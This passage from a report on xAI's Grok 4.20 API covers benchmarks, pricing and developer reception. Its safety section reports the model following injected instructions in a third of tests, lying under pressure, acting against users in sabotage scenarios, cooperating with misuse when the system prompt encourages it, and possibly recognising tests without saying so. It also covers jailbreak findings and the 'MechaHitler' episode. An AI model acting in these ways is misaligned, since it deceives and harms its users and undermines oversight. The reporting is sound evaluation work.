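The model's best position is 34th of 138, with a score of 88.64 per cent, and its worst is 78th of 79, with 0.31 per cent. It ranks well only on tests where its score is also high. Nine of the ten results that rank it in the bottom fifth are scores below 50 per cent, so they probably come from harder tests, on which newer models have improved most.

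The good rankings may also overstate how well the model performs. Four of the five are in tables of 138 models or more, which probably include many old ones. The rankings do not show how Grok 4.20 compared with its rivals in March, because Vals AI has kept adding models. The results also may not apply to the April revision, because Vals AI promised to update them when xAI changed the model but has logged no update since 13 March.

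### Research papers

Two papers on language tested Grok 4.20 alongside other models. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in several languages, the reasoning model scored 0.74, the same as Claude Opus 4.7 and slightly above GPT-5.4's 0.72. But the much older Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.73 and 0.75, so the benchmark hardly separates the leading models on this measure. The result suggests that Grok 4.20 was competitive, but it is little evidence that it was better than any particular rival.

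*A Komi-Yazva–Russian Parallel Corpus and Evaluation Protocol* (2026) tested translation between Russian and Komi-Yazva, a language with very few speakers in Russia's Perm region. Across 92 items, Grok 4.20 averaged 1.64 with no examples in the prompt and 3.01 with four. Models have probably seen very little Komi-Yazva in training, which would explain why a few examples helped so much. A developer working with a rare language could try the same thing at almost no cost.

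### xAI's safety results

xAI did publish a safety document, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), about four weeks after it opened the API. It has the same date as the April revision, 7 April, and mostly covers "the final deployed checkpoint", so its results may be for that revision and not the launch version. These are the company's own tests. xAI also gave outside evaluators an early version of the model, but the card doesn't include their findings.

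Unlike Artificial Analysis' launch tests, some of the results cover Grok 4.20 with several agents. Lower is better throughout the table.

| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20, one agent | Grok 4.20, several agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful chat requests answered | – | 0% | 0% |
| The same, with a user jailbreak | – | 1% | 2% |
| Malicious agent tasks attempted (AgentHarm) | – | 30% | – |
| Successful prompt injections (AgentDojo) | – | 33% | – |
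| Lies under pressure (MASK) | 43% | 27% | – |
| Answers changed after a misleading hint | 7% | 4% | 3% |
| Calibration error, in percentage points | 58 | 19 | 26 |

Grok 4.20 refused almost all harmful requests in chat, even with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). It was much less safe as an agent, where it went along with 30 per cent of openly malicious tasks, such as fraud and harassment, without any jailbreak.

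Prompt injection matters more to an ordinary developer. An attacker hides an instruction in a web page or document, and the model follows it while reading the text. The attack worked in a third of xAI's tests. A program that lets Grok 4.20 read outside material should therefore not let it send money or delete files without a person's approval. xAI gives no figure for the multi-agent model, even though that model can read many web pages for a single question.

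The calibration test compares how sure the model says it is with how often it is right. xAI asked for an answer and a confidence level on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence, and calculated

error = √[Σ (*n*ᵦ ÷ *N*) × (confidenceᵦ − accuracyᵦ)²],

where *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* is the total. If the model is always 80 per cent sure and gets 60 per cent right, the error is 20 points.

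Grok 4's error of 58 points was very large. The fall to 19 fits the AA-Omniscience result, since a model that can detect its likely errors is better able to decline to answer. The two tests used different questions and came from different organisations, so the improvement over Grok 4 is probably not a quirk of one benchmark.

The calibration error was seven points higher with several agents than with one. If agents that check each other's work made the model more careful, the error should have been lower. This doesn't settle whether the agents reduce false answers, because calibration measures confidence, not the number of mistakes. But it is one of the few published comparisons of the two modes on the same questions, and it goes against the popular explanation for Grok 4.20's low hallucination rate.

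xAI also ran an automated audit, in which a program invents scenarios that put pressure on the model to misbehave. Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 18 per cent of the agent scenarios, compared with 16 per cent for Grok 4. When the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) encouraged misuse, the rate rose to 32 per cent, while Grok 4's stayed at 16. xAI calls this a side effect of following system prompts better. An app that lets its customers write their own system prompts would be particularly exposed.

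The model did better in other parts of the audit. It acted against its user in 14 per cent of the sabotage scenarios, down from 23 per cent for Grok 4, and supported users' delusions half as often. In 9 per cent of cases it mentioned that it might be in a test. xAI acknowledges that the model could also have recognised a test without saying so.

For the card, xAI also tested the model, with its safeguards off, on knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Grok 4.20 scored 54 per cent on a test of practical virology, where the human baseline was 22 per cent. On questions about cloning genes, xAI's table lists 67 per cent for the model and 60 for people, although xAI writes that the model did worse. xAI says it added filters for restricted questions about biology and chemistry in response to these results.

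### Microsoft's evaluation

Microsoft, which resells the reasoning model through its Azure cloud service, did its own safety evaluation. Its catalogue page describes the model as less safe than the others that Microsoft evaluated and sells directly through Azure. Microsoft found a higher risk of harmful content, including hateful, sexual and violent material and content that glorifies self-harm, and found that jailbreaks succeeded significantly more often than on other models.

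That is hard to reconcile with the 1 per cent in xAI's model card. The most likely explanation is that the two companies used different attacks. xAI tried its own jailbreak templates, each in a single message. A model can learn to resist familiar templates and still fail against new ones. Microsoft earns money when customers use the model, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

Microsoft requires Azure customers to add a safety message to the system prompt and to use its content filter. It warns that these measures probably won't remove all the risks and tells customers to test the model themselves before putting it into a product. Developers who buy directly from xAI have even more reason to do so, because they don't get Microsoft's filter.

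## Price and features against competing APIs

In mid-March 2026, running the Intelligence Index on Grok 4.20 cost about half as much as on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and about a sixth as much as on GPT-5.4. Grok 4.20 scored nine points lower than either. Its price advantage applied mostly to shorter prompts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored slightly higher on the index, was cheaper for prompts above 200,000 tokens.

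### List prices in mid-March 2026

| Model | Price | Price for long prompts | Context window (tokens) | Intelligence Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.20 | $2/$6 | $4/$12 from 200,000 tokens | 2 million | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50/$15 | $5/$22.50 above 272,000 | 1.05 million | 57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | $2/$12 | $4/$18 above 200,000 | 1 million | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5/$25 | No surcharge | 1 million | 53 |
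| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3/$15 | No surcharge | 1 million | 51 |
| GLM-5 | $1/$3.20 | None listed | 205,000 | 50 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | $0.20/$0.50 | – | 2 million | about 39 |

The rivals' prices come from the companies' own pages: OpenAI's *GPT-5.4*, Google's price list for the Gemini API, and Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. The price of GLM-5, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, comes from a May copy of Z.ai's *Pricing*, so the March price may have been slightly different. Its context window comes from Price Per Token's *GLM 5 API Pricing 2026* (2026). Some blogs wrongly give Gemini 3.1 Pro a context window of 2 million tokens.

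The scores for the Claude models and GLM-5 are from a February report by The Decoder. The score for Grok 4.1 Fast is calculated from the nine-point gap that gu-log reported.

Grok 4.20 had the same input price as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and was cheaper only on output. For the 15-page contract with a 1,000-token summary, Grok 4.20 cost 2.6 cents, Gemini 3.2 cents and GPT-5.4 4 cents. If each model also used 3,000 reasoning tokens, the costs would be 4.4, 6.8 and 8.5 cents.

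Google's cheaper Gemini 3 Flash Preview looks like a closer competitor. It cost $0.50/$3, a quarter of Grok 4.20's input price and half its output price. The Decoder's February chart apparently placed it between GLM-5, at 50, and Grok 4, which scored six points less than Grok 4.20. It may have been nearly as good as Grok 4.20 for much less money.

### What long prompts cost

Anthropic dropped its surcharge for long prompts on 13 March, a few days after xAI opened the Grok 4.20 API. A request of 900,000 tokens then cost the same per token as one of 9,000. This surprised Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, because OpenAI and Google both charged more for prompts above a certain length.

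The change made Grok 4.20 look much less cheap for long documents. The next table shows the price of a request with a 2,000-token answer and no reasoning tokens.

| Prompt (tokens) | Grok 4.20 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | $0.21 | $0.28 | $0.22 | $0.33 | $0.55 |
| 250,000 | $1.02 | $0.66 | $1.04 | $0.78 | $1.30 |
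| 900,000 | $3.62 | $4.55 | $3.64 | $2.73 | $4.55 |
| 1.5 million | $6.02 | Too long | Too long | Too long | Too long |

At 250,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 was the cheapest of the five because its surcharge started at a higher token count. At 900,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 cost a quarter less than Grok 4.20. These figures assume that xAI's surcharge applied from launch, which is almost certain, and that every model splits a document into the same number of tokens, which is only roughly true.

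Only the Grok models could take the 1.5-million-token prompt, and Grok 4.1 Fast could do so for 30 cents before any surcharge. The case for Grok 4.20 was therefore limited to very long prompts that needed a better model than Grok 4.1 Fast, and there is no published evidence of how well Grok 4.20 performed at that length. Anthropic did publish a score for Opus 4.6 at 1 million tokens, 78.3 per cent on a long-context test called MRCR v2, and claimed it was the highest of any leading model.

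Rate limits can also prevent new customers from using all of a large context window. OpenAI limited developers on its lowest paid tier to 500,000 tokens a minute for GPT-5.4, less than half the length of a prompt that fills the window. Anthropic applied its normal rate limits at every prompt length.

### What the same work cost

List prices are misleading because models use very different numbers of tokens for the same work. The cost to run the Intelligence Index accounts for this because every model gets the same tests.

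| Model | Intelligence Index | Cost to run | Cost per index point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.20 | 48 | $484 | $10.08 |
| GLM-5 | 50 | $547 | $10.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | $892 | $15.65 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 54 | $1,650 | $30.56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51 | $2,304 | $45.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53 | $2,486 | $46.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57 | $2,950 | $51.75 |

The Grok figure comes from gu-log's copy of a thread by Artificial Analysis and is probably right. In April, Artificial Analysis put the cost of Grok 4.3 at $395, around 20 per cent less than the revised Grok 4.20, which puts the latter at about $494.

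The other costs come from two articles by the education company DeepLearning.AI, *GPT-5.4’s Higher Performance, Higher Price* and, for GPT-5.2, *Gemini Takes the Lead*. The first article attributes the $2,950 to GPT-5.4 Pro, a separate model that OpenAI priced at $30/$180. That must be a mistake, because at $180 per million, $2,950 would buy at most 16 million output tokens, about half of what Grok 4.20 reportedly wrote on the same tests without reasoning. The Decoder also gives the score of 57 to GPT-5.4, without "Pro".

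A developer who switched from Grok 4.20 to GLM-5 to halve the bill might have ended up paying slightly more. GLM-5's input price was 50 per cent of Grok 4.20's and its output price 53 per cent, so with the same number of tokens its run would have cost between $242 and $258. It actually cost $547. Assuming that Artificial Analysis paid Z.ai's price, GLM-5 must have used a little over twice as many tokens.

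According to gu-log, Grok 4.20's run cost roughly 70 per cent less than Grok 4's. The lower prices could have saved at most 60 per cent, so Grok 4.20 must also have used at least a quarter fewer tokens.

Long agent tasks can widen these differences. An agent usually has to send the whole history of the task back to the model at each turn. If each turn adds *m* tokens, the total input after *n* turns is

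*m* + 2*m* + … + *nm* = *mn*(*n* + 1)/2.

If each turn adds 1,000 tokens and resends the earlier text, a 20-turn task uses 210,000 input tokens and a 10-turn task uses 55,000, about a quarter as many. Artificial Analysis said of Grok 4.6 in August that a model that reaches a comparable answer in half the turns has a cost advantage well beyond its price per token. Caching reduces the cost of the repeated text but doesn't eliminate it.

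GPT-5.4 may be an example. Its prices were 25 per cent higher than Gemini's, and DeepLearning.AI's article says it needed twice as many tokens. Together, these differences would make its run 2.5 times as expensive as Gemini's, but it was 3.3 times as expensive. Extra turns in the agent tasks could account for the rest.

### What cost per point hides

Grok 4.20 had the lowest cost per index point in the table, but this is a poor way to choose a model because it counts every point equally, whether or not the model can do the job. A model that scored 10 at a cost of $50 would cost $5 a point, half as much as Grok 4.20, but would be useless for most work.

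GLM-5 scored two points higher than Grok 4.20 and cost $63 more, or about $31 a point. Gemini scored nine points higher than Grok 4.20 and cost $408 more, or $45 a point. GPT-5.4 cost $2,058 more than Gemini but scored the same, so a developer needed another reason to choose it, such as its strength in coding.

The ratio also depends on reasoning effort, which Artificial Analysis set to "xhigh" for GPT-5.4 and "max" for Opus 4.6. Both models would normally cost less at lower effort, and might lose only a few points. Grok 4.20 had no equivalent setting. The index is also an average, so it doesn't show that Grok 4.20 was very good at telephone support and poor at office work.

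### Features

All of the leading APIs could call functions, search the web and take images as input, so the differences were mostly in the details.

GPT-5.4 had a wider set of tools than Grok 4.20. Its tools included computer use, in which the model operates a screen, and a hosted shell, in which it runs commands on OpenAI's servers. Neither appears among xAI's built-in tools. Grok 4.20's most distinctive tool was X search. GPT-5.4 also had five levels of reasoning effort under one model name, from "none" to "xhigh", while developers using Grok 4.20 had to choose between separate reasoning and non-reasoning models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview could process audio and video.

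Web search had quite different prices:

| API | Web search |
| --- | --- |
| xAI | $5 per 1,000 searches |
| Z.ai | $10 per 1,000 searches |
| Google | 5,000 prompts a month free, then $14 per 1,000 searches |

Google was the cheapest for a small app because of its free allowance. If every prompt leads to one search, xAI becomes cheaper at about 7,800 searches a month. That figure could be lower, because Gemini can run several searches for one prompt and Google charges for each once the free prompts run out.

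### The multi-agent model and its alternatives

xAI wasn't alone in selling research as a single request. OpenAI and Google had both offered deep-research agents through their APIs since 2025. The unusual part of xAI's offer was the choice between 4 and 16 agents at the ordinary token price.

A developer could also build a team of agents from another company's model. This takes more work, but the developer can log every message and see which agent found what, whereas xAI encrypts its sub-agents' work.

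The table roughly estimates the cost of the pricing section's question about the week's news by applying March prices to the tokens and 21 searches it used.

| Model | Tokens | Searches | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.20 multi-agent | 16.7 cents | 10.5 cents | 27.2 cents |
| GLM-5 | 9.0 cents | 21.0 cents | 30.0 cents |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, free searches used up | 21.6 cents | 29.4 cents | 51.0 cents |

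This compares only the rates, because a team built on another model would use a different number of tokens. GLM-5's much lower token price would have saved nothing in this example, because Z.ai charged twice as much per search. With GPT-5.4, the tokens alone would have cost 27 cents.

OpenAI also sold GPT-5.4 Pro, which used more computation on hard questions and cost twelve times as much as GPT-5.4. The same tokens would have cost about $4.40 on GPT-5.4 Pro, sixteen times as much as the whole Grok request. OpenAI listed no discount for cached input on that model.

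### When Grok 4.20 was worth choosing

Suppose a software company has 10,000 coding tasks a month, and Grok 4.20 costs it an average of 5 cents a task. The table below shows what each model's monthly bill would be if the cost per task were proportional to the cost of running the Intelligence Index. The last two columns show how many extra tasks each model would have to get right to make up for its higher bill.

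| Model | Monthly bill | Extra successes needed if a failure costs $10 | If a failure costs 20 cents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.20 | $500 | – | – |
| GLM-5 | $565 | 7 | 325 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | $921 | 42 | 2,107 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2,568 | 207 | Impossible |
| GPT-5.4 | $3,048 | 255 | Impossible |

If an engineer on $60 an hour spends ten minutes finding and fixing a failure, that failure costs $10. Gemini would then make up for its higher price by succeeding on 42 more tasks out of 10,000 than Grok 4.20, or 0.42 percentage points. It would very likely have been the better buy, since it led the Intelligence Index on agentic coding, according to The Decoder, and Grok 4.20 failed almost three fifths of the tasks on Terminal-Bench Hard. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 could easily have paid for themselves too, as they needed an improvement of less than three percentage points.

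A failure might cost 20 cents if an automatic test catches it and the program tries again. Gemini would then need to do 21 points better than Grok 4.20 to justify its higher price, which is a large margin. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wouldn't justify theirs even if Grok 4.20 failed every task. Grok 4.20 or GLM-5 would have been the sensible choice.

Grok 4.20 was good value for factual questions where a wrong answer does real harm, because it guessed less than its rivals, and for jobs with a lot of output that can be checked automatically. Grok 4.1 Fast was a better first choice for sorting support tickets, at a tenth of the input price. Sonnet 4.6 was cheaper for a 500,000-token set of contracts.

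Z.ai published GLM-5's weights, so a hospital or bank with suitable hardware could run the model without sending its records to another company. It could also keep using the same model for as long as it liked, whereas xAI can change or withdraw Grok 4.20.

### Prices in December 2026

These comparisons are out of date because all five companies in the March table have since released newer models. The table below gives more recent prices and the cost of two requests. The first is the contract summary without reasoning, and the second is one step of a long agent task, with a 100,000-token prompt (90,000 tokens of it cached) and a 1,000-token answer.

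| Model | Price | Cached input, per million | Context window (tokens) | Contract summary | Agent step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.20 | $1.25/$2.50 | $0.20 | 1 million (xAI's figure) | 1.5 cents | 3.3 cents |
| Grok 4.7 | $2/$6 | $0.50 | 500,000 | 2.6 cents | 7.1 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2/$10 | $0.10 | 1.05 million | 3.0 cents | 3.9 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8/$40 | $0.40 | 1.05 million | 12.0 cents | 15.6 cents |
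| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8/$40 | $0.20 | – | 12.0 cents | 13.8 cents |
| GLM-5.3 | $1.40/$4.40 | $0.28 | 1 million | 1.8 cents | 4.4 cents |

The OpenAI prices are from 18 November, the day after both models came out, and come from two pages on the price tracker ModelIndex, *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026). The Claude price comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Doubleword's *GLM 5.3* gives one host's September price for the open-weight GLM-5.3, and other hosts may charge different prices. The table gives Grok 4.20's context window from xAI's documentation, although Artificial Analysis still lists 2 million tokens.

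Grok 4.20 is still cheap at $1.25 for input and $2.50 for output, compared with the medians of $2 and $10 that Artificial Analysis gives for comparable models. Grok 4.3 has the same price as Grok 4.20, but xAI returned to Grok 4.20's launch price of $2/$6 for Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. According to SpaceXSI, Grok 4.7 costs $4/$12 for prompts above 200,000 tokens, which was also Grok 4.20's long-prompt price at launch.

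Cached input is the exception, at $0.50 against Grok 4.20's $0.20. The price of cached input matters a great deal for agents. Grok 4.7 is cheaper than GPT-6.2 Sol for the contract but costs almost twice as much for the agent step. It could still be cheaper for a whole task if it takes fewer steps. In July, Artificial Analysis put Grok 4.5's cost at $0.31 per Intelligence Index task and counted it among the most cost-efficient models near the frontier.

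xAI advertised Grok 4.7 in September as half the price of comparable models. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) set it beside GPT-5.6 Sol, at $4/$20, and Claude Fable 5.1, at $10/$50. Within two months OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Sol at half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same input price as Grok 4.7.

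## How developers received it and what replaced it

Few developers seem to have written about using the Grok 4.20 API, and OpenRouter's customers used it far less than the most popular models. xAI released Grok 4.3 less than eight weeks after opening the API, and three more models by September. All three Grok 4.20 variants were still available in early December 2026, and the multi-agent model has no successor.

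### What developers said

There seem to be no detailed accounts by named developers who used the API in March or April 2026. Much of the commentary from those weeks, including gu-log's post of 13 March, relied on Artificial Analysis' tests. The post found the model cheap and honest but still behind the best. It said xAI had made real progress since Grok 4, but that the leaders were also improving.

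Praise on resellers' sites is even weaker evidence. OpenRouter, Vercel and Oracle all credit Grok 4.20 with "industry-leading speed" in nearly identical passages, probably because they all worked from xAI's own description.

Test results therefore remain the best evidence on the model's coding, tool use and refusals to guess. There is hardly any evidence of how reliable it was in daily work.

Willison, the developer who blogs about language models, tried Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast within about a day of their release. *13 posts tagged “xai”* (Willison, 2026) lists nothing on Grok 4.20, but it also lists nothing on Grok 4.1 Fast, 4.3 or 4.5, so he may have become less interested in xAI's models generally.

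The quiet reception isn't very surprising. xAI published no full announcement, the consumer version had already been out for three weeks, and the model trailed its main rivals on the best-known composite score.

Grok 4.3 drew more comment. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, a 1 May thread titled *Grok 4.3* reached 141 points. The user mythz liked the model's speed and value for money, and maz1b found its price surprising next to comparable models. xiphias2 thought it was only on par with the Chinese models for coding. These comments can't be applied to Grok 4.20, which had cost $2/$6 until about the day before.

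### Trust in xAI

Some people in that thread objected to xAI regardless of the model. One user, happosai, had lost trust in the company when Grok's system prompt included material about the killing of Boers in South Africa. Another, alfiedotwtf, trusted Musk's model less than the Chinese ones.

This problem was older than Grok 4.20. In July 2025, in the same week that xAI launched Grok 4, its chatbot posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison wrote at the time that xAI would have to "do a lot better" if it expected developers to build on Grok. He also complained that Grok 4 had no model card. (Grok 4.20 did get one.)

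xAI blamed instructions in the system prompt, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison pointed out that this line was missing from the prompts xAI had published. A few days later xAI explained two further problems, this time in Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI changed the system prompt to discourage both and put the changes on GitHub, where anyone could read them.

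A second dispute arose in July 2026 over Grok Build, xAI's coding tool. Developers discovered that running it in a folder could upload the whole folder to xAI's cloud storage. One user who ran it in a home directory reported that it had uploaded SSH keys, a password database and personal photos. Musk promised to delete all the data. xAI said it had respected the choice of users who turned uploading off, but had kept other users' data by default in the early beta. It ended that default on 12 July and released the tool's source code. The dispute didn't involve the Grok 4.20 API, but developers might reasonably consider it when deciding whether to send company documents to xAI.

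The complaint most relevant to API customers was about short notice. In May 2026, xAI told developers it would retire Grok 4.1 Fast and several other models on the 15th. Willison quoted one developer, apparently from the project SpeechMap, who said, "I will never depend on one of your products again." The developer had just spent time and money moving to Grok 4.1 Fast, had less than two weeks to replace it, and saw no fast, cheap alternative.

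SpeechMap picked Grok 4.1 Fast in March, the month Grok 4.20 came out. This is only one project's decision, and it may have come before the launch, but it fits the difference in price, since Grok 4.1 Fast cost a tenth as much as Grok 4.20 for input.

xAI's original notice warned that requests to the old models would stop working. The company later softened this. According to xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, it redirects the requests to newer models, mostly Grok 4.3, and charges the newer model's price. For the 15-page contract summary, without reasoning tokens, the effect depends on the old model:

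| Model before the redirect | Cost before | Cost with Grok 4.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.25 cents | 1.5 cents |
| Grok 4 | 4.5 cents | 1.5 cents |

Costs fell by two thirds for Grok 4 customers but rose sixfold for Grok 4.1 Fast customers. The redirect kept programs from breaking but didn't resolve the complaint about price.

### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter publishes the number of tokens its customers use with each model, and these counts are the best public evidence of which models developers used. The figures below combine input and output tokens.

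| Model | Period in 2026 | Tokens | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.20 | 31 March, the day of the listing | 4.15 million | – |
| Grok 4.20 | One day in April | 1.5 billion | – |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | One month, around January | 1.98 trillion | 66 billion |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | One week, around 1 April | 4.65 trillion | 664 billion |

The two Grok 4.20 counts come from OpenRouter. The figure for Grok Code Fast 1, xAI's earlier coding model, comes from an OpenRouter ranking (2026) that placed it third. *OpenRouter Rankings April 2026* (2026), an analysis by the marketing agency Digital Applied, gives the figure for MiMo-V2-Pro, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi that led the rankings at the time.

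At its daily rate in April, Grok 4.20 would have processed about 10.5 billion tokens in a week. MiMo-V2-Pro processed more than 400 times as many in a week, and Grok Code Fast 1 had averaged 44 times Grok 4.20's daily rate. The Grok 4.20 rate comes from a single day, which is a small sample and may not fall in the same week as the MiMo-V2-Pro figure, but neither problem could plausibly explain gaps this large.

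There seems to be no record of Grok 4.20's rank that spring, or of weekly totals for the multi-agent model. OpenRouter handled 1 trillion tokens a day in February and over 3 trillion by May, according to Sacra's *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy* (2026). Grok 4.20's share in April was therefore between 0.05 and 0.15 per cent, so it must have been far from the top.

Token counts favour cheap models, and Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) warns that they understate companies whose tokens cost 10 to 30 times as much as others'. But even if each Grok 4.20 token were counted 30 times, MiMo-V2-Pro's total would still have been about 15 times as large.

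At the launch price, the April day's traffic would have cost about $3,200, 90 per cent of it for input, ignoring cached input and the surcharge for long prompts. Customers sent 28 input tokens for each output token, compared with three on the first day, so they had probably moved from short trial questions to long documents or agents that resend their history. Some of the growth may also have come from programs that had used the separate beta listing since 12 March.

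OpenRouter's figures leave out developers who bought directly from xAI or through a cloud provider. A large company with its own xAI contract could have used more tokens in a day than all of OpenRouter's customers combined. xAI doesn't appear to have published any usage figures for Grok 4.20, so total usage is unknown.

### Where developers could buy it

Oracle was the first of the three big cloud providers to offer Grok 4.20, and the only one of them to carry the multi-agent model. Cloudflare also carried it.

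| Service | Available from | Reasoning | Non-reasoning | Multi-agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | 24 March 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google Cloud | 7 April (non-reasoning), 14 April (reasoning) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Azure | 8 April | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cloudflare | 1 May at the latest | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first date comes from an Oracle release note, and Google's dates come from Google Cloud's page for the model. Microsoft's is the date Moneypenny (2026) announced a public preview, at xAI's own price of $2/$6, in *Grok 4.20 is now available in Microsoft Foundry*.

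The date Cloudflare added the models is less certain. The example requests in its documentation ran on 1 May, but only with the reasoning and multi-agent models. LatestLY's *xAI Deepens Partnership with Cloudflare* (2026) reported on 4 June that Cloudflare had integrated all of xAI's models, and Noqta (2026) listed the non-reasoning model among those Cloudflare offered that month.

The services differed in the models, limits and access they offered. Microsoft's catalogue gives the reasoning model a context window of 262,000 tokens, about an eighth of what xAI offered at launch, and limits output to 8,192 tokens. Developers who wanted Grok 4.20 for long documents would have had little reason to buy it there. Moneypenny promoted a "swarm" of specialised agents as a key idea behind the model, but Microsoft lists only the reasoning and non-reasoning variants. Oracle offers the multi-agent model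 only through its API, not in its web console, so customers can't try it there before writing code.

These listings don't show that anyone used the model. Cloud providers add models so that customers can buy them through an existing account, and they may carry many that few people choose. Microsoft's retirement schedule from June covers more than 100 models. Token counts, revenue or customers' descriptions of what they built would be evidence of use, but the providers don't seem to have published any of these for Grok 4.20.

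The timing probably hurt as well. Google Cloud added the reasoning model on 14 April, 16 days before Grok 4.3 came out. A company that takes a month to test and approve a new model would have finished after xAI replaced it.

### The models that followed

Grok 4.3 was the direct replacement for Grok 4.20. Oracle's *Use xAI Grok 4.3 in OCI Generative AI* (2026) describes it as the same scale as Grok 4.20 with an improved architecture. Its knowledge runs to December 2025, three months later than Grok 4.20's. It also combined the reasoning and non-reasoning models under one name. xAI cut Grok 4.20 to the same price at about the same time, so most new projects had little reason to choose Grok 4.20.

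| Model | Available | Context window (tokens) | Reasoning effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.20 | March 2026 | 1 million (2 million at launch) | Separate models |
| Grok 4.3 | 30 April | 1 million | None, low, medium, high |
| Grok 4.5 | July | – | Low, medium, high |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August | 500,000 | Low, medium, high, xhigh |
| Grok 4.7 | September | 500,000 | Low, medium, high, xhigh |

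From Grok 4.5 onwards, xAI concentrated on coding, agents and office work. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) presents the model as better at staying on a task over many steps. To train it, the company had Grok 4.5 produce new example solutions, filtered out the bad ones, and then gave the new model practice on a wide range of agent tasks. The company noticed that on longer tasks, Grok 4.6 more often tested its work before moving on. Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* similarly describes Grok 4.7 as working longer on difficult tasks and checking its work.

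No later Grok model has a multi-agent variant in the API. xAI's guide, updated on 24 November, still lists `grok-4.20-multi-agent` as the only supported model. xAI hasn't explained why. It may have decided that the same tokens are better spent on one agent that works longer and checks itself, which would fit the research on teams with equal token limits. Or too few developers may have used the multi-agent model to justify another one.

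Developers who want a team of agents built on Grok 4.7 have to write the program that runs the team. They could start from the source code of Grok Build, since it includes a prompt for sub-agents and its licence allows reuse.

### Whether Grok 4.20 is still available

Artificial Analysis was still measuring the speed of the reasoning and non-reasoning models on 1 December 2026, and OpenRouter was still sending requests to the multi-agent model in early December. Google Cloud also listed the reasoning and non-reasoning models in late November, alongside Grok 4.3, 4.6 and 4.7.

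The multi-agent model may not be reliable, though. OpenRouter reported uptimes of 61 and 72 per cent for its two routes to the model over the previous three days. Both routes lead to xAI, so their failures probably overlap, and a developer could find the model unavailable more than a quarter of the time, compared with about 11 per cent if the routes failed independently. Three days is a short period and may have included an unusual outage, but anyone who depends on the model should still have a fallback, such as sending the question to Grok 4.7 with web search.

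xAI doesn't appear to have set a retirement date for any of the three variants. It left all of them off the May retirement list, and SpaceXSI's release notes have no notice about them up to November. The notes are a poor guide, however, because they didn't mention the May retirements either. xAI's migration guides are a better place to check.

Some resellers have their own dates:

- **Azure** plans to retire the reasoning and non-reasoning models on 6 April 2027, according to a schedule that Microsoft published by June. It names no replacement.
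- **Oracle** had no fixed date in June. Oracle's *Model Retirement Dates (On-Demand Mode)* suggests Grok 4.3 as the replacement for the reasoning and non-reasoning models, and nothing for the multi-agent model.
- **LLM Gateway** switched off the multi-agent model's beta name on 27 March, 18 days after the launch, as LLM Gateway's *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent Beta (0309)* records. xAI itself still accepts that name.

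The May retirements suggest that xAI could withdraw Grok 4.20 quickly. Grok 4.1 Fast lasted six months, and Grok 4.20 has already been available for almost nine. Popularity may not protect it much, since xAI also retired Grok Code Fast 1, which had been the third most used model on OpenRouter a few months earlier. Willison wondered whether xAI had been running the retired models in Colossus, the data centre whose whole capacity Anthropic had just arranged to use. That would explain the hurry, but it is speculation. xAI has since given more warning at least once, announcing in September that it would retire an image model on 2 November.

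If xAI handles Grok 4.20 as it handled the models it retired in May, programs that use it will keep working, but their requests will go to a newer model. Requests to the reasoning model could go to any later model, though developers should check the effort setting, because xAI redirected the older reasoning models to Grok 4.3 at low effort. The only close match for the non-reasoning model is Grok 4.3 with effort set to "none", because the models released after Grok 4.3 always reason. xAI has no equivalent for the multi-agent model.
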